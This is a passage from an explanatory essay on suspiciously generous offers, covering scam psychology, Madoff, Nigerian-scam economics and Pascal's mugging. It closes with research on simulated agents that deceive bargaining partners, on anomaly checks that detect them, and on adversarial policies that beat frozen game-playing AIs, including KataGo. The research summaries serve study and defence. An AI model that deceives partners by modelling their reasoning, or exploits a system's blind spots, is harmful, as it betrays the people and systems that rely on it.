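If people are looking for the offerer's reason, giving them one should reduce their suspicion. In one experiment, 300 Americans imagined that a woman in a park recommended a path with a nice view. Their willingness to take it averaged 1.56 on a scale from −3 to +3. When she also offered them $20 to walk down it, the average fell to −0.56. When she also explained that she was on a game show and would win if they went that way, the average rose to 0.70.

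In another experiment, about 290 people considered flights between two Indonesian islands. Two airlines charged $235 and $275. When a third charged $205, willingness to fly with it averaged 5.26 on a scale from −10 to +10. When it charged $15, the average fell to −1.07, but rose to 1.44 if participants read in their guidebook that the airline's seats were small and uncomfortable. This defect made the $15 flight more appealing because people had been imagining something worse, such as frequent crashes.

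The reason restored only about 60% of the lost willingness in the park and 40% on the flight. The guidebook has no obvious stake in the ticket sale, but a robber's accomplice could tell the same story as the woman in the park. Young (2024) notes in *Overly good deals put us off* that a spurious explanation may therefore lead people to accept deals they would otherwise suspect. Vonasch and colleagues think the name "Black Friday" may help shops in this way by giving customers a reason for the discounts.

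Young also cautions that most of the evidence concerns what people said they would do in imaginary and sometimes extreme situations. Other motives may contribute. In Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem ‘Too Good to Be True’*, the psychologist Rachel McCloy suggests that people may be reluctant to owe a generous stranger. This could apply to the cookies, though hardly to a cheap airline ticket. Kellogg Insight's *How Offering a Product for Free Can Backfire* describes a theory that customers focus more on inconvenience and other drawbacks when there is no price to consider. That might explain why people turn down free things, but the cookie was free in both versions of the experiment, and the $15 flight had a price.

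### Refusing real bargains

These experiments measured how suspicious people were, but did not test whether their suspicion was justified. The cookies were harmless, and about four in five of the people offered $2 to eat one got neither the cookie nor the money.

A buyer who refuses every very generous offer will miss some real bargains. In the camera table, one of the eleven sellers offering 80% off is honest, and turning him away costs her £800. Accepting all eleven offers would cost her more, because the other ten sellers would take £200 each. But if a phone call to each shop's landlord exposes seven of the ten scams and never casts doubt on the honest seller, she can accept the remaining four offers, gaining £800 on one and losing £600 in total on the other three. If she can pay on delivery, after opening the box, she risks hardly anything and can try them all. A very generous offer is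 therefore a good reason to check, and a reason to refuse only if she can neither check nor limit her loss.

### Frauds that stay below the threshold

Scammers can work out the same table. If 40% off attracts buyers most, a scammer has no reason to offer 80%. Suppose all 50 scammers in the table move to 40%, where there are also 50 honest sellers. A buyer who accepts an offer there now gains £400 half the time and loses £600 the other half, for an average loss of £100. So 40% is no longer her best choice, and 80% is now safe because only the honest seller is left there. Scammers can exploit any fixed threshold they know about in the same way.

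The financier Bernard Madoff made modest promises. His investment business collapsed in December 2008 and turned out to be a *Ponzi scheme*, in which the operator pays existing investors with money from new ones. Much of that money came through a fund called Fairfield Sentry, which reported an average return of 10.59% a year from December 1990 to October 2008. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 9.64% a year over the same period. An investor who compared only these two figures would have seen a good but not extraordinary lead of about one percentage point.

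The steadiness of the returns was much harder to believe. Madoff said he bought shares in large companies and protected them with put options, which pay out if the market falls below a set level. To pay for this protection, he sold call options, which gave their buyers any gains above a set level. In *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, Bernard and Boyle (2009) tested whether this strategy could have produced his results. They simulated it month by month on historical data, with the two levels set 5% below and 5% above the index. Volatility here is the standard deviation of the yearly return, which measures how much the return varies around its average.

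| Investment, 1990–2008 | Average yearly return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Madoff's reported results | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| Simulated version of his strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% |
| S&P 500 | 9.64% | 14.28% |

The strategy could plausibly have earned what Madoff reported, but not so smoothly. Bernard and Boyle measure this with the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility. It was 2.47 for Madoff's reported returns and 0.66 for the simulated strategy. Even the simulation overstated the strategy's returns, because it assumed that both kinds of option were equally expensive relative to their risk. Options that protect against a fall actually cost more, and allowing for this cut the simulated return by about five percentage points a year.

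By a rough calculation that assumes monthly returns follow a bell curve, the simulated strategy would lose money in about 80 of the 215 months. According to Sherwood News, Madoff reported gains in 198 of them and a worst monthly loss of 0.64%.

While Madoff's scheme was still running, traders, consultants and other fund managers questioned in Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* how consistent his returns were, though not necessarily how high. An exhibit published by the SEC, the American financial regulator, contains a warning from someone whose firm had sold a similar product. That product had delivered about two-thirds of the market's return for a third of the risk, and lost money in months when the market fell. Madoff claimed 80% of the market's return for a third of the risk, with only three losing months out of 87. The writer believed this was impossible.

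Bernard and Boyle cite a calculation that skill at choosing shares would have had to add 8.5% a year to explain Madoff's reported returns, before allowing for the true price of options. They add that someone who could pick shares that well would not have needed to buy so much protection against losses.

So Madoff's offer was too good under the definition used here, but to see this, investors had to compare its return with its risk and know something about what options cost. Most looked at the reported returns and his reputation as a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange. Bernard and Boyle conclude that the returns were designed to please even the most cautious investor. Such an investor is perhaps also the least likely to think she is being tempted.

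### Scams that are incredible on purpose

Other scammers make no effort to be believable. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* describes the standard email. Someone posing as an attorney asks for a foreigner's help to move a fortune out of Nigeria and offers a generous share of it. If the recipient agrees, the scammer asks for advance payments to make the transfer possible. Almost every internet user has heard of this trick, yet scammers still mention Nigeria when they could just as easily name another country.

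Cormac Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, explains the choice by treating the scammer as someone with a detection problem of his own. A few recipients are viable targets, who will eventually pay. The rest will not. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but persuading someone who has replied can take weeks. As StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) puts it, people who reply and later drop out without paying are false positives for the scammer, and they cost him time. His profit is

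(viable people who reply × gain from each) − (other people who reply × cost of each)

Suppose he writes to a million people, of whom 100 are viable. Each viable person who replies earns him £2,000 after expenses, and every other reply wastes £20 of his time. The next table compares three emails, again with invented numbers. In the last column, only 10 of the million are viable, and a tenth as many viable people reply.

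| Email | Viable people who reply | Others who reply | Profit with 100 viable people | Profit with 10 viable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 80 | 10,000 | −£40,000 | −£184,000 |
| Far-fetched | 50 | 500 | £90,000 | £0 |
| Absurd | 10 | 20 | £19,600 | £1,600 |

The plausible email finds the most victims but loses money, because the scammer spends his time writing to people who will see through him before they pay. The far-fetched one puts off 30 of those victims, but it also puts off 9,500 people who would have replied and never paid. Mentioning Nigeria helps filter these people out, since anyone who has heard of the scam, or would think to look it up, deletes the email.

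In the last column, viable people are ten times rarer. The scammer has to switch to the absurd email to make any profit, and his victims fall from 50 to one. Herley shows more generally that a tenfold drop in density can reduce the number of victims found by a factor of 1,000. The scammer must then pick out viable people accurately to find enough of them to make money, but he can learn what they look like only by finding many of them. An email that makes people select themselves avoids this problem because he doesn't need to know what they look like.

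The flyingpenguin security blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* objects that this is close to a tautology, like observing that some fish bite worms and concluding that worms catch fish. It adds that the argument neglects the biases that stop victims from recognising the danger even after friends and banks have warned them. The second objection is partly fair, because the model assumes that viable people exist without explaining why. But the model isn't a tautology, because it implies that absurd emails earn more only when replies are expensive to handle and victims are rare. If each wasted reply cost £1 instead of £20, the plausible email would earn £150,000 from the 100 viable people and the far-fetched one £99,500, so a scammer who found a cheap way to answer replies would do better to write more convincing emails.

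It is less certain that scammers name Nigeria for this reason. The model shows only that doing so can be profitable. The UK Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009), a report by psychologists at the University of Exeter, observes that some scammers copy earlier scams. They would then keep using a far-fetched letter that made money, whether or not anyone understood why it worked.

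Most recipients can easily dismiss such an email by applying the rule. They learn little from this about how well the rule would protect them from a scammer who was trying to convince them, because this scammer had decided not to try.

### Why a large prize can still draw people in

Scammers keep announcing enormous prizes even though the phantom-cost experiments suggest that very generous offers put people off. One reason is that a scammer doesn't need to persuade the average person. If a huge prize repels 99.9% of recipients and attracts the rest, a mass mailing can still make money. A lottery or prize draw also gives a reason for handing a stranger a fortune, so the offer may not seem as unexplained as $100 for eating an ice cream.

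The Office of Fair Trading report also describes *phantom fixation*, in which the scammer gets the target to imagine having the money or the cure. The target becomes so intent on it that the payment looks trivial by comparison. A £20 fee might seem like a lot for a raffle ticket, but very little next to a £100,000 prize. A vivid prize can also arouse so much hope or greed that people read the rest of the letter less carefully and miss the signs of a scam.

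The evidence for this rule includes interviews with 25 people who had lost money to scams and a computer analysis of the wording of 583 scam letters, emails and web pages. Words about money and prizes came up in every interview. This is weak support, since it would be hard to discuss losing money to a prize scam without such words, and people who explain a bad decision afterwards may not remember how they made it. The text analysis is more useful because it does not depend on memory. It showed that scammers most consistently used appeals to trust and authority and to strong desires.

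Some of the victims told the interviewers that they had noticed something wrong with the offer but treated it as a bet at long odds. With a £20 fee and a £100,000 prize, the bet looks sensible. Someone who is 99.9% sure that the letter is a scam still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the prize, worth £100 on average.

The first mistake in this calculation is to treat £20 as the full price, when it is usually only the first payment. According to the Office of Fair Trading report, victims of foreign lottery scams receive repeated demands for more money to release their winnings. Having already paid makes it harder to stop. The gambler has also overlooked that an honest organiser could deduct £20 from the £100,000 and send the rest, so the request for a fee is strong evidence of a scam.

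A subtler mistake is to choose a small probability and keep it fixed as the prize grows. If 2% of letters announcing a £1,000 prize were genuine, paying £20 to claim it would break even. Paying £20 to claim a £100,000 prize is a worse bet if fewer than 1 in 5,000 letters announcing it are genuine. The Office of Fair Trading report recommends that people who receive an unsolicited offer ask how much they could lose instead of what they might gain, which at least draws their attention away from a figure the scammer made up. This advice leaves open how quickly doubt should grow with the size of a promise, and a scammer can always promise more. Philosophers discuss this problem in a puzzle called Pascal's mugging.

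## Pascal's mugging: promises that outgrow any doubt

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about a stranger who offers no evidence but promises so much that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify paying him. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) named the problem after Blaise Pascal's wager, which holds that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs whatever one might give up by believing in God. Unlike the wager, the mugging involves only finite stakes. In Yudkowsky's version, the mugger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaced the threat with an offer.

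### How Pascal loses his wallet

In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks a stranger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

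The mugger then claims to have magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of happy life. Before naming an amount, he asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he values happy days in proportion to their number. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Multiplied by Pascal's probability, that is worth 100 happy days, or 100 times as much as the wallet. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

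The argument for paying has three premises:

1. A rational person follows expected utility theory and chooses the option with the highest average value.
2. There is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.
3. As the stranger promises more, the probability that he will deliver falls more slowly than the promise grows.

If all three are true, then for any price there is a promise large enough to justify paying it.

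### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Pascal could challenge the third premise by becoming more doubtful as the promises grow, but Yudkowsky worried that a well-known formal rule for setting priors does not make him doubtful fast enough. In *Solomonoff induction*, which is a mathematical version of a preference for simple explanations, a hypothesis loses half its prior probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

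A short description can specify an enormous number, so this penalty is less severe than it sounds. In numbers of the form 10^(10^*k*), the exponent is a 1 followed by *k* zeros, so raising *k* by one takes only one more symbol. A decimal digit is worth about 3.3 bits, so the extra symbol cuts the probability to about a tenth. If the story about a magical stranger takes 332 bits to describe, its prior is about 10^−100 before he names a number.

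| *k* | Lives he promises to save | Probability | Average number of lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^10 | 10^−101 | 10^−91 |
| 2 | 10^100 | 10^−102 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10^1,000 | 10^−103 | 10^897 |
| 4 | 10^10,000 | 10^−104 | 10^9,896 |

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that Bostrom's figures are too small to show this difficulty. Yudkowsky would give a stranger's magical powers a probability below 1 in 10^18, low enough to reject an offer of 1,000 quadrillion days. The penalty for complexity fails only against numbers produced by repeated exponentiation, like those in the lower rows of the table.

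The problem can arise without a mugger. An agent's expected utility is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's probability times the value of what would happen if it were true. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), the agent gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could describe and that fits its data. These probabilities may shrink quickly, but they must stay above a computable lower bound. If the agent's values are also computable and unbounded, infinitely many terms in the sum are at least 1 in size, so the sum doesn't converge. It does converge if the values are bounded.

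Such an agent cannot compare paying the mugger with walking away, because neither option has a defined value. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly. The proof assumes that the agent values only its own perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about how you perceive your family instead of the family itself. He suggests several ways to avoid the problem, such as considering fewer hypotheses, and thinks bounded utility may be the simplest.

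### Doubting the mugger's word

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) describes a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first, but Pascal does when he states his probability before he hears the promise. Once Pascal has said 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger only has to promise more than 10 quadrillion days.

Pascal could instead wait to hear the promise, then lower his confidence at least in proportion to the amount. He already does something like this with money. If he thinks he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, the offer is worth a tenth of a livre on average. If he thinks he has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting 20,000 livres, the offer is still worth the same, so the mugger gains nothing by raising the amount. As with other generous offers, Pascal can defend this by treating the size of the promise as evidence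 of fraud, since a liar can promise a large amount as easily as a small one.

One objection to doubting larger promises more is that magic differs from money. Fewer people can pay 20,000 livres than 100, but a wizard who can grant any finite amount of happiness could grant a larger amount as easily as a smaller one. If Pascal gives any fixed probability above zero to meeting a wizard who keeps all his promises, his confidence in a particular promise cannot fall below that probability. The mugger can then promise enough happiness to outweigh Pascal's doubt. To avoid this, Pascal would have to give such a wizard a probability of zero, and then no evidence could ever change his mind.

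Suspicion about motives does not reduce the probability nearly enough to offset the size of the promise. If a liar is a million times more likely than a real wizard to promise 10^1,000 lives, the average in the third row of the table falls from 10^897 lives to 10^891.

One reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post argued that paying the mugger might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky adds that the possibilities would have to balance almost perfectly for that. If the stranger's promise makes him even slightly more likely to save people than to kill them, that difference, multiplied by so many lives, still outweighs the five dollars.

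### A reputation for paying

The mugger's calculation covers only one encounter, but someone who pays once may face more demands. Another reader of the 2007 post objected that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him by making claims with big enough numbers, and other people would find out.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recommends committing in advance to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that create a gain overall. This is a strong reply to a threat, because a mugger who wants money has no reason to threaten someone who never gives in. But it does not help with Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers what looks like a trade that creates a gain overall.

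A reputation for accepting such offers would also attract liars. If it brings Pascal a thousand extra frauds for each stranger who would have approached him anyway, the probability he assigns to any one of them being genuine should fall about a thousandfold. But each mugger can offset this by promising a thousand times as much. If Pascal believes that every deal gains him 99 happy days on average, he should welcome more muggers. If he can afford to pay only one, he should wait for a bigger promise, and a bigger one is always possible.

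The prospect of repeated muggings is a good reason to distrust any method that recommends paying, but it does not show which premise is false. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. They then consider how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

### Penalties for large claims, whoever makes them

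The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty that does not depend on the mugger's motives. *Pascal's Muggle* explains that in a world of *X* people, only a handful can ever be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. Someone who does not know which person she is should therefore put her chance of being one of them at roughly 1 in *X*. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*.

If the stranger promises to save *X* lives, the average number saved is then *X* × 1/*X*, which is one, however large *X* is. Saving one life for five dollars would still be a bargain. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the customer accepts this reasoning and haggles the stranger down to a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity, which makes the offer nearly worthless. He notes that the reasoning behind the leverage penalty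 can count points in a network of causes instead of people, so it can also apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the happy days to one person.

His main worry is that the leverage penalty could make someone ignore overwhelming evidence. Suppose the stranger promises to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100), and his listener gives this a prior of one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky to show her he is serious. Under the penalty, she still shouldn't believe him, because no experience could be a googolplex times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. The chance that her brain has malfunctioned and invented the scene is far greater than one in a googolplex.

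The same problem arises when no adversary is involved. In Yudkowsky's example, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data from telescopes. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people. Anyone who applied the leverage penalty strictly would have to reject the equations, because if they were true, people alive today would have enormous influence over whether those descendants exist.

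Evidence may still change her behaviour. If the tear in the sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest than when he is lying, the probability that he is honest rises from 1/*X* to a billion/*X*, and the average number of lives saved rises from one to a billion. She should then pay him, while remaining almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky, who left the problem open, finds this reasoning "a bit suspicious", though better than ignoring the sky. He would rather conclude that his prior had been wrong and reconsider it, but only if the stranger had really opened the sky, not just asked him to imagine it.

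Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a more general discount in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, a 2011 blog post that Wikipedia's *Pascal’s mugging* cites. The idea is to treat a claimed benefit as an unreliable measurement and combine it with a prior about how large such benefits usually are. In a simple version, the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If someone claims a benefit of *X*, and the typical error in such claims is *s*, the adjusted estimate is

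*X* / (1 + *s*²)

When a claim is pure guesswork, its error may be as large as the claim itself. A claim of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. But a claim of 10 with an error of only 0.5 shrinks only to 8, because the evidence for it is better.

This advice is useful for comparing charities or investments, where the prior can come from experience. It is less convincing as a solution to Pascal's mugging, because a bell curve assumes that enormous benefits almost never occur. The probability of a benefit of 40 or more is below 10^−300. The simplicity prior makes huge benefits far more probable, so someone who uses it cannot rely on this discount.

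### A lottery that nobody has rigged

Suppose Pascal meets a lottery machine instead of a mugger. He knows for certain that a ticket gives him a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of winning 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and he must give up one happy day to get it. The odds are the same as in the alley, but the machine has no motives and does not reveal who played. Doubts about honesty, worries about reputation and discounts for unreliable claims therefore no longer apply. If it is still right for Pascal to refuse the ticket, he has to reject one of the first two premises.

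A real choice can come close to Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint. Pascal doesn't need to trust him, because the stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it.

One solution is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. If Pascal values no outcome at more than a trillion ordinary happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of even the best outcome is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day to him. He can then refuse both the mugger and the machine without deciding whether anyone is lying.

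Another response is to ignore tiny probabilities. Someone who bought a ticket every second for 80 years would have only about a 1 in 4 million chance of winning, so the average of 100 days per ticket is a poor guide to what would happen to her. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that some probabilities are small enough to violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but admits that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

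Both solutions have drawbacks, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die that night.

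Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless* if it recommends giving up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize.
- It is *timid* if it sometimes lets a person turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning it.
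- It is *non-transitive* if it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Limiting value leads to timidity. Suppose ten billion happy years is close to the limit, and a coin toss decides between those years and an hour of misery. If someone offers to increase the prize to 10^80 years in exchange for one more second of misery if the coin lands tails, a person with such a limit may refuse. She may also still bet on long shots. In a near-perfect world, a policy that helps everyone a little adds almost nothing to a total that is already close to the limit. She might then prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true, because a world with that past would have more room for improvement.

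Ignoring every outcome below some probability threshold can mean ignoring likely outcomes too, because any outcome can be divided into unlikely ones. A person could spend ten happy years in many slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and ignoring all of them would mean ignoring the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the unusually good and unusually bad outcomes of a gamble, except to break ties. But then saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a large enough prize with a probability of 0.000011 is still better than any certain good. A mugger who knew the threshold would need only enough evidence to raise the probability of his story above it.

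Accepting recklessness also has drawbacks. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, although every prize is finite. A reckless person who has just won such a gamble would therefore give up her winnings, whatever they were, to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, under weak assumptions, she must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any guaranteed finite reward, as in Pascal's original wager.

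## How a better reasoner exploits a weaker one

Bostrom's mugger could promise enough to overcome Pascal's doubts because he knew how Pascal made decisions, while Pascal knew very little about him. Researchers have studied this kind of imbalance with simulated bargainers, some of which can predict how the other side will interpret each offer, and with game-playing programs that lose to much weaker opponents.

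### Layers of "I think that you think"

*Depth of mentalising* is the number of layers of "I think that you think" that an agent can model. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, number the levels from −1 upwards. The first three might look like this when two people haggle over a rug:

- A seller at level −1 has no model of the buyer. He follows a simple habit, such as taking £5 off whenever she refuses, or never changing his price.
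- A buyer at level 0 assumes that the seller has a habit of this kind and tries to work out which. If his price falls when she refuses, she keeps refusing. If it doesn't, she pays or leaves.
- A seller at level 1 assumes that the buyer is at level 0, and he also models what she believes about him. He can hold his price through her first three refusals, so that she takes him for a seller who never changes it.

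In these models each agent assumes that the other reasons one level below it. The buyer cannot correctly model the level 1 seller, because his plan depends on what he expects her to do. To predict him, she would have to predict her own decision, which depends on her prediction of him. An agent that could model others at its own level or above would therefore need a complete model of itself, which the theory rules out as a paradox of self-reference. Standard game theory avoids this loop by assuming that each side already knows how the other will play, but bargainers seldom do.

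The buyer can't model how an agent who reasons more deeply than she does thinks, but she might still notice that sellers who hold out three times often give in at the fourth refusal, even if she doesn't know why.

### A sender that passes for a machine

Alon and colleagues simulated this situation with a 12-round *ultimatum game*. In each round, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, both get nothing.

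The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three kinds of sender, all at level −1. The first picks one of the eleven possible offers at random. The other two try to keep as much as they can, and gain from a deal only if they keep more than a threshold, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. These two start with offers near zero and offer more after a refusal. Once the receiver accepts an offer, they repeat it for the rest of the game.

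The receiver should refuse a threshold sender's low offers, because refusing pushes later offers up. It should accept every offer from a random sender, because the next offer doesn't depend on what the receiver does and refusing only loses money. When the senders really were at level −1, the receiver quickly worked out which kind it faced and did well.

A level 1 sender can simulate this reasoning. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that it faces a random sender. The level 1 sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

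Bayesian updating never exposes the trick, because a random sender makes each possible offer with probability 1/11. Suppose the sender offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times. A random sender would produce that sequence about once in 3.1 trillion games, as rarely as any other sequence of twelve offers, however mixed. The low offers are therefore never evidence against a random sender. They aren't evidence for a threshold sender either, since it would have kept offering 0.5 after the receiver accepted.

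On average, a deceptive sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. The high opening offer reduces the sender's share at first, but the receiver's false belief lasts for the rest of the game. Alon and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier work on shopping, where a buyer feigned interest in an item she did not want so that the seller would charge less for the one she did.

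The receiver errs here because its list of hypotheses is incomplete, as was that of the recipient of the prophet's letters who had not allowed for an unknown trick. Suppose the receiver also allowed for a sender that offers 0.1 half the time after the first round, and initially considered it a thousand times less likely than a random sender. Each offer of 0.1 would favour this new type over the random one by 5.5 to 1, and five such offers would bring the odds to about 5 to 1 in its favour. But a sender that can simulate the receiver would know about the new type and could choose a pattern that it doesn't cover.

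### Noticing that no explanation fits

The defence that Alon and colleagues propose does not require the receiver to guess the trick. They compare the problem to that of ants whose colony contains a parasite disguised as an ant. It may look right, but it feasts when it should be working. After each offer, the receiver asks whether any sender it knows of would plausibly have behaved this way:

1. It compares the offers so far with those that each known type would typically make. One version of this check counts how often each offer appears. Another simulates many games against the type, compresses the simulated sequences with an ordinary file-compression program, and does the same with the real one. A sequence that keeps repeating 0.1 compresses much more than random offers usually do.
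2. It compares the money it has received with what it would expect to have received from each type by then.
3. It rules out any type that fails either check, and never reconsiders it.
4. If at least one type is left, it carries on as before. If none is left, it abandons its model of the sender and refuses every further offer.

The first check succeeds where Bayesian updating failed because it tests whether a type fits at all. Updating only compares the known types with one another, so one of them always comes out ahead, however badly they all fit. A random sender is as likely to produce the repetitive sequence as any particular mixed one, but there are vastly more mixed sequences, so it nearly always produces one of those.

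The second check would also catch this example. If the receiver accepts everything, a random sender's offers add up to about 6 units over twelve rounds, and chance typically moves that total by about 1.1. The offers in the example, one of 0.5 and eleven of 0.1, add up to only 1.6.

Refusing every offer also costs the receiver money, because it gives up whatever the sender would still have offered. The threat of refusal works only because the sender can simulate the receiver and foresee the refusals. In a zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues instead have the suspicious player switch to minimax play, which protects it without a threat.

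### How the senders responded

The deceptive senders still posed as random ones, but they had to vary their offers to pass the first check and raise some of them to pass the second. In one setting this cut the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender eventually repeated itself too often and set off a check anyway, which ended the dealings.

The sender with the 0.5 threshold played only when the checks were lax. A random sender offers 0.5, or half the money, on average, and a sender with this threshold gains nothing by keeping the other half. Under strict checks, it could not imitate a random sender closely enough and still profit, so it declined to play. The sender with the 0.1 threshold could offer half the money and still be 0.4 ahead, so it usually kept playing until the checks would have forced it to make unprofitable offers.

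However, the receiver does not always earn more when it limits the sender's advantage. Against the sender with the 0.1 threshold, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no checks. The outcome is more equal when both sides get very little than when the sender gets most of the money, but the receiver would have earned more by tolerating the deception.

Strict checks can also wrongly reject a sender that really is random. Such a sender sometimes repeats an offer or makes several low ones in a row. A strict receiver takes this as proof of deception and refuses every later offer, because it never reconsiders a type it has ruled out. Even if the checks had only a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a random sender in each round, independent of the other rounds, they would do so at some point in 46% of 12-round games. The refusals also achieve nothing, since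 a random sender does not respond to them. No single setting was best against all the senders.

These are simulations with three known types of sender, one level of receiver and a deceiver that knows exactly how the receiver reasons. We cannot learn from them how often people would raise false alarms, or whether they would carry out a threat that costs them money. Alon and colleagues point out that the checks cannot distinguish deception from an innocent error in the receiver's model, and may even react to a partner that is more generous than expected. A deceiver that knows the settings can also calculate when the alarm will go off and stay just short of it. But to do so it must give the receiver more, so the checks can limit the receiver's losses even when they fail to catch anyone.

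### What makes one reasoner "better"

The level 1 sender's advantage comes from having an accurate copy of the receiver's reasoning, while the receiver has no accurate model of the sender, rather than from greater general intelligence. A sender that reasons just as deeply but misjudges the receiver might open with a high offer and give money away. More depth can even be a handicap in this model, because each agent assumes that its opponent is exactly one level below it, so an agent several levels above a simple opponent would also misread that opponent.

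An agent can also predict its target without layers of mentalising, by practising against a copy of the target until it finds behaviour that makes the target fail. Machine-learning researchers call a policy trained this way against one particular opponent an *adversarial policy*.

Adam Gleave described an early experiment of this kind in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He and his colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned sports such as football and sumo wrestling by playing against copies of themselves, a method called *self-play*. The robots had trained for between 500 million and 2 billion time steps. Gleave's team stopped the robots from learning any further and trained opponents against them for at most 20 million steps, which takes less than a day on a desktop computer.

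In a simulated penalty shoot-out, a goalkeeper trained against the kicker made no attempt to block the ball. It fell over and wriggled on the ground, and the kicker often failed to kick or fell over too. A goalkeeper that flailed at random looked much the same to a human but did not have this effect, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the result. The trained goalkeeper had learned particular movements that triggered a fault in the kicker.

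When the researchers replaced the kicker's view of the goalkeeper with a fixed value, the kicker resisted the attack. But it did terribly against a normal goalkeeper, because it could no longer respond to what the goalkeeper did. Similarly, refusing to hear a persuasive stranger's arguments can protect someone from a scam but also make them miss an honest offer.

These robots were not very good at football. Gleave told Filan that he expected attacks to be much harder against programs that search several moves ahead, since an attacker would have to fool them even after they had calculated the consequences of a mistake.

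### Beating a champion without playing well

Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player can capture a group of stones by enclosing it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

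The adversary played by the same rules as KataGo, but during training it could run KataGo's network on any position, and it used this to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves. KataGo was again frozen.

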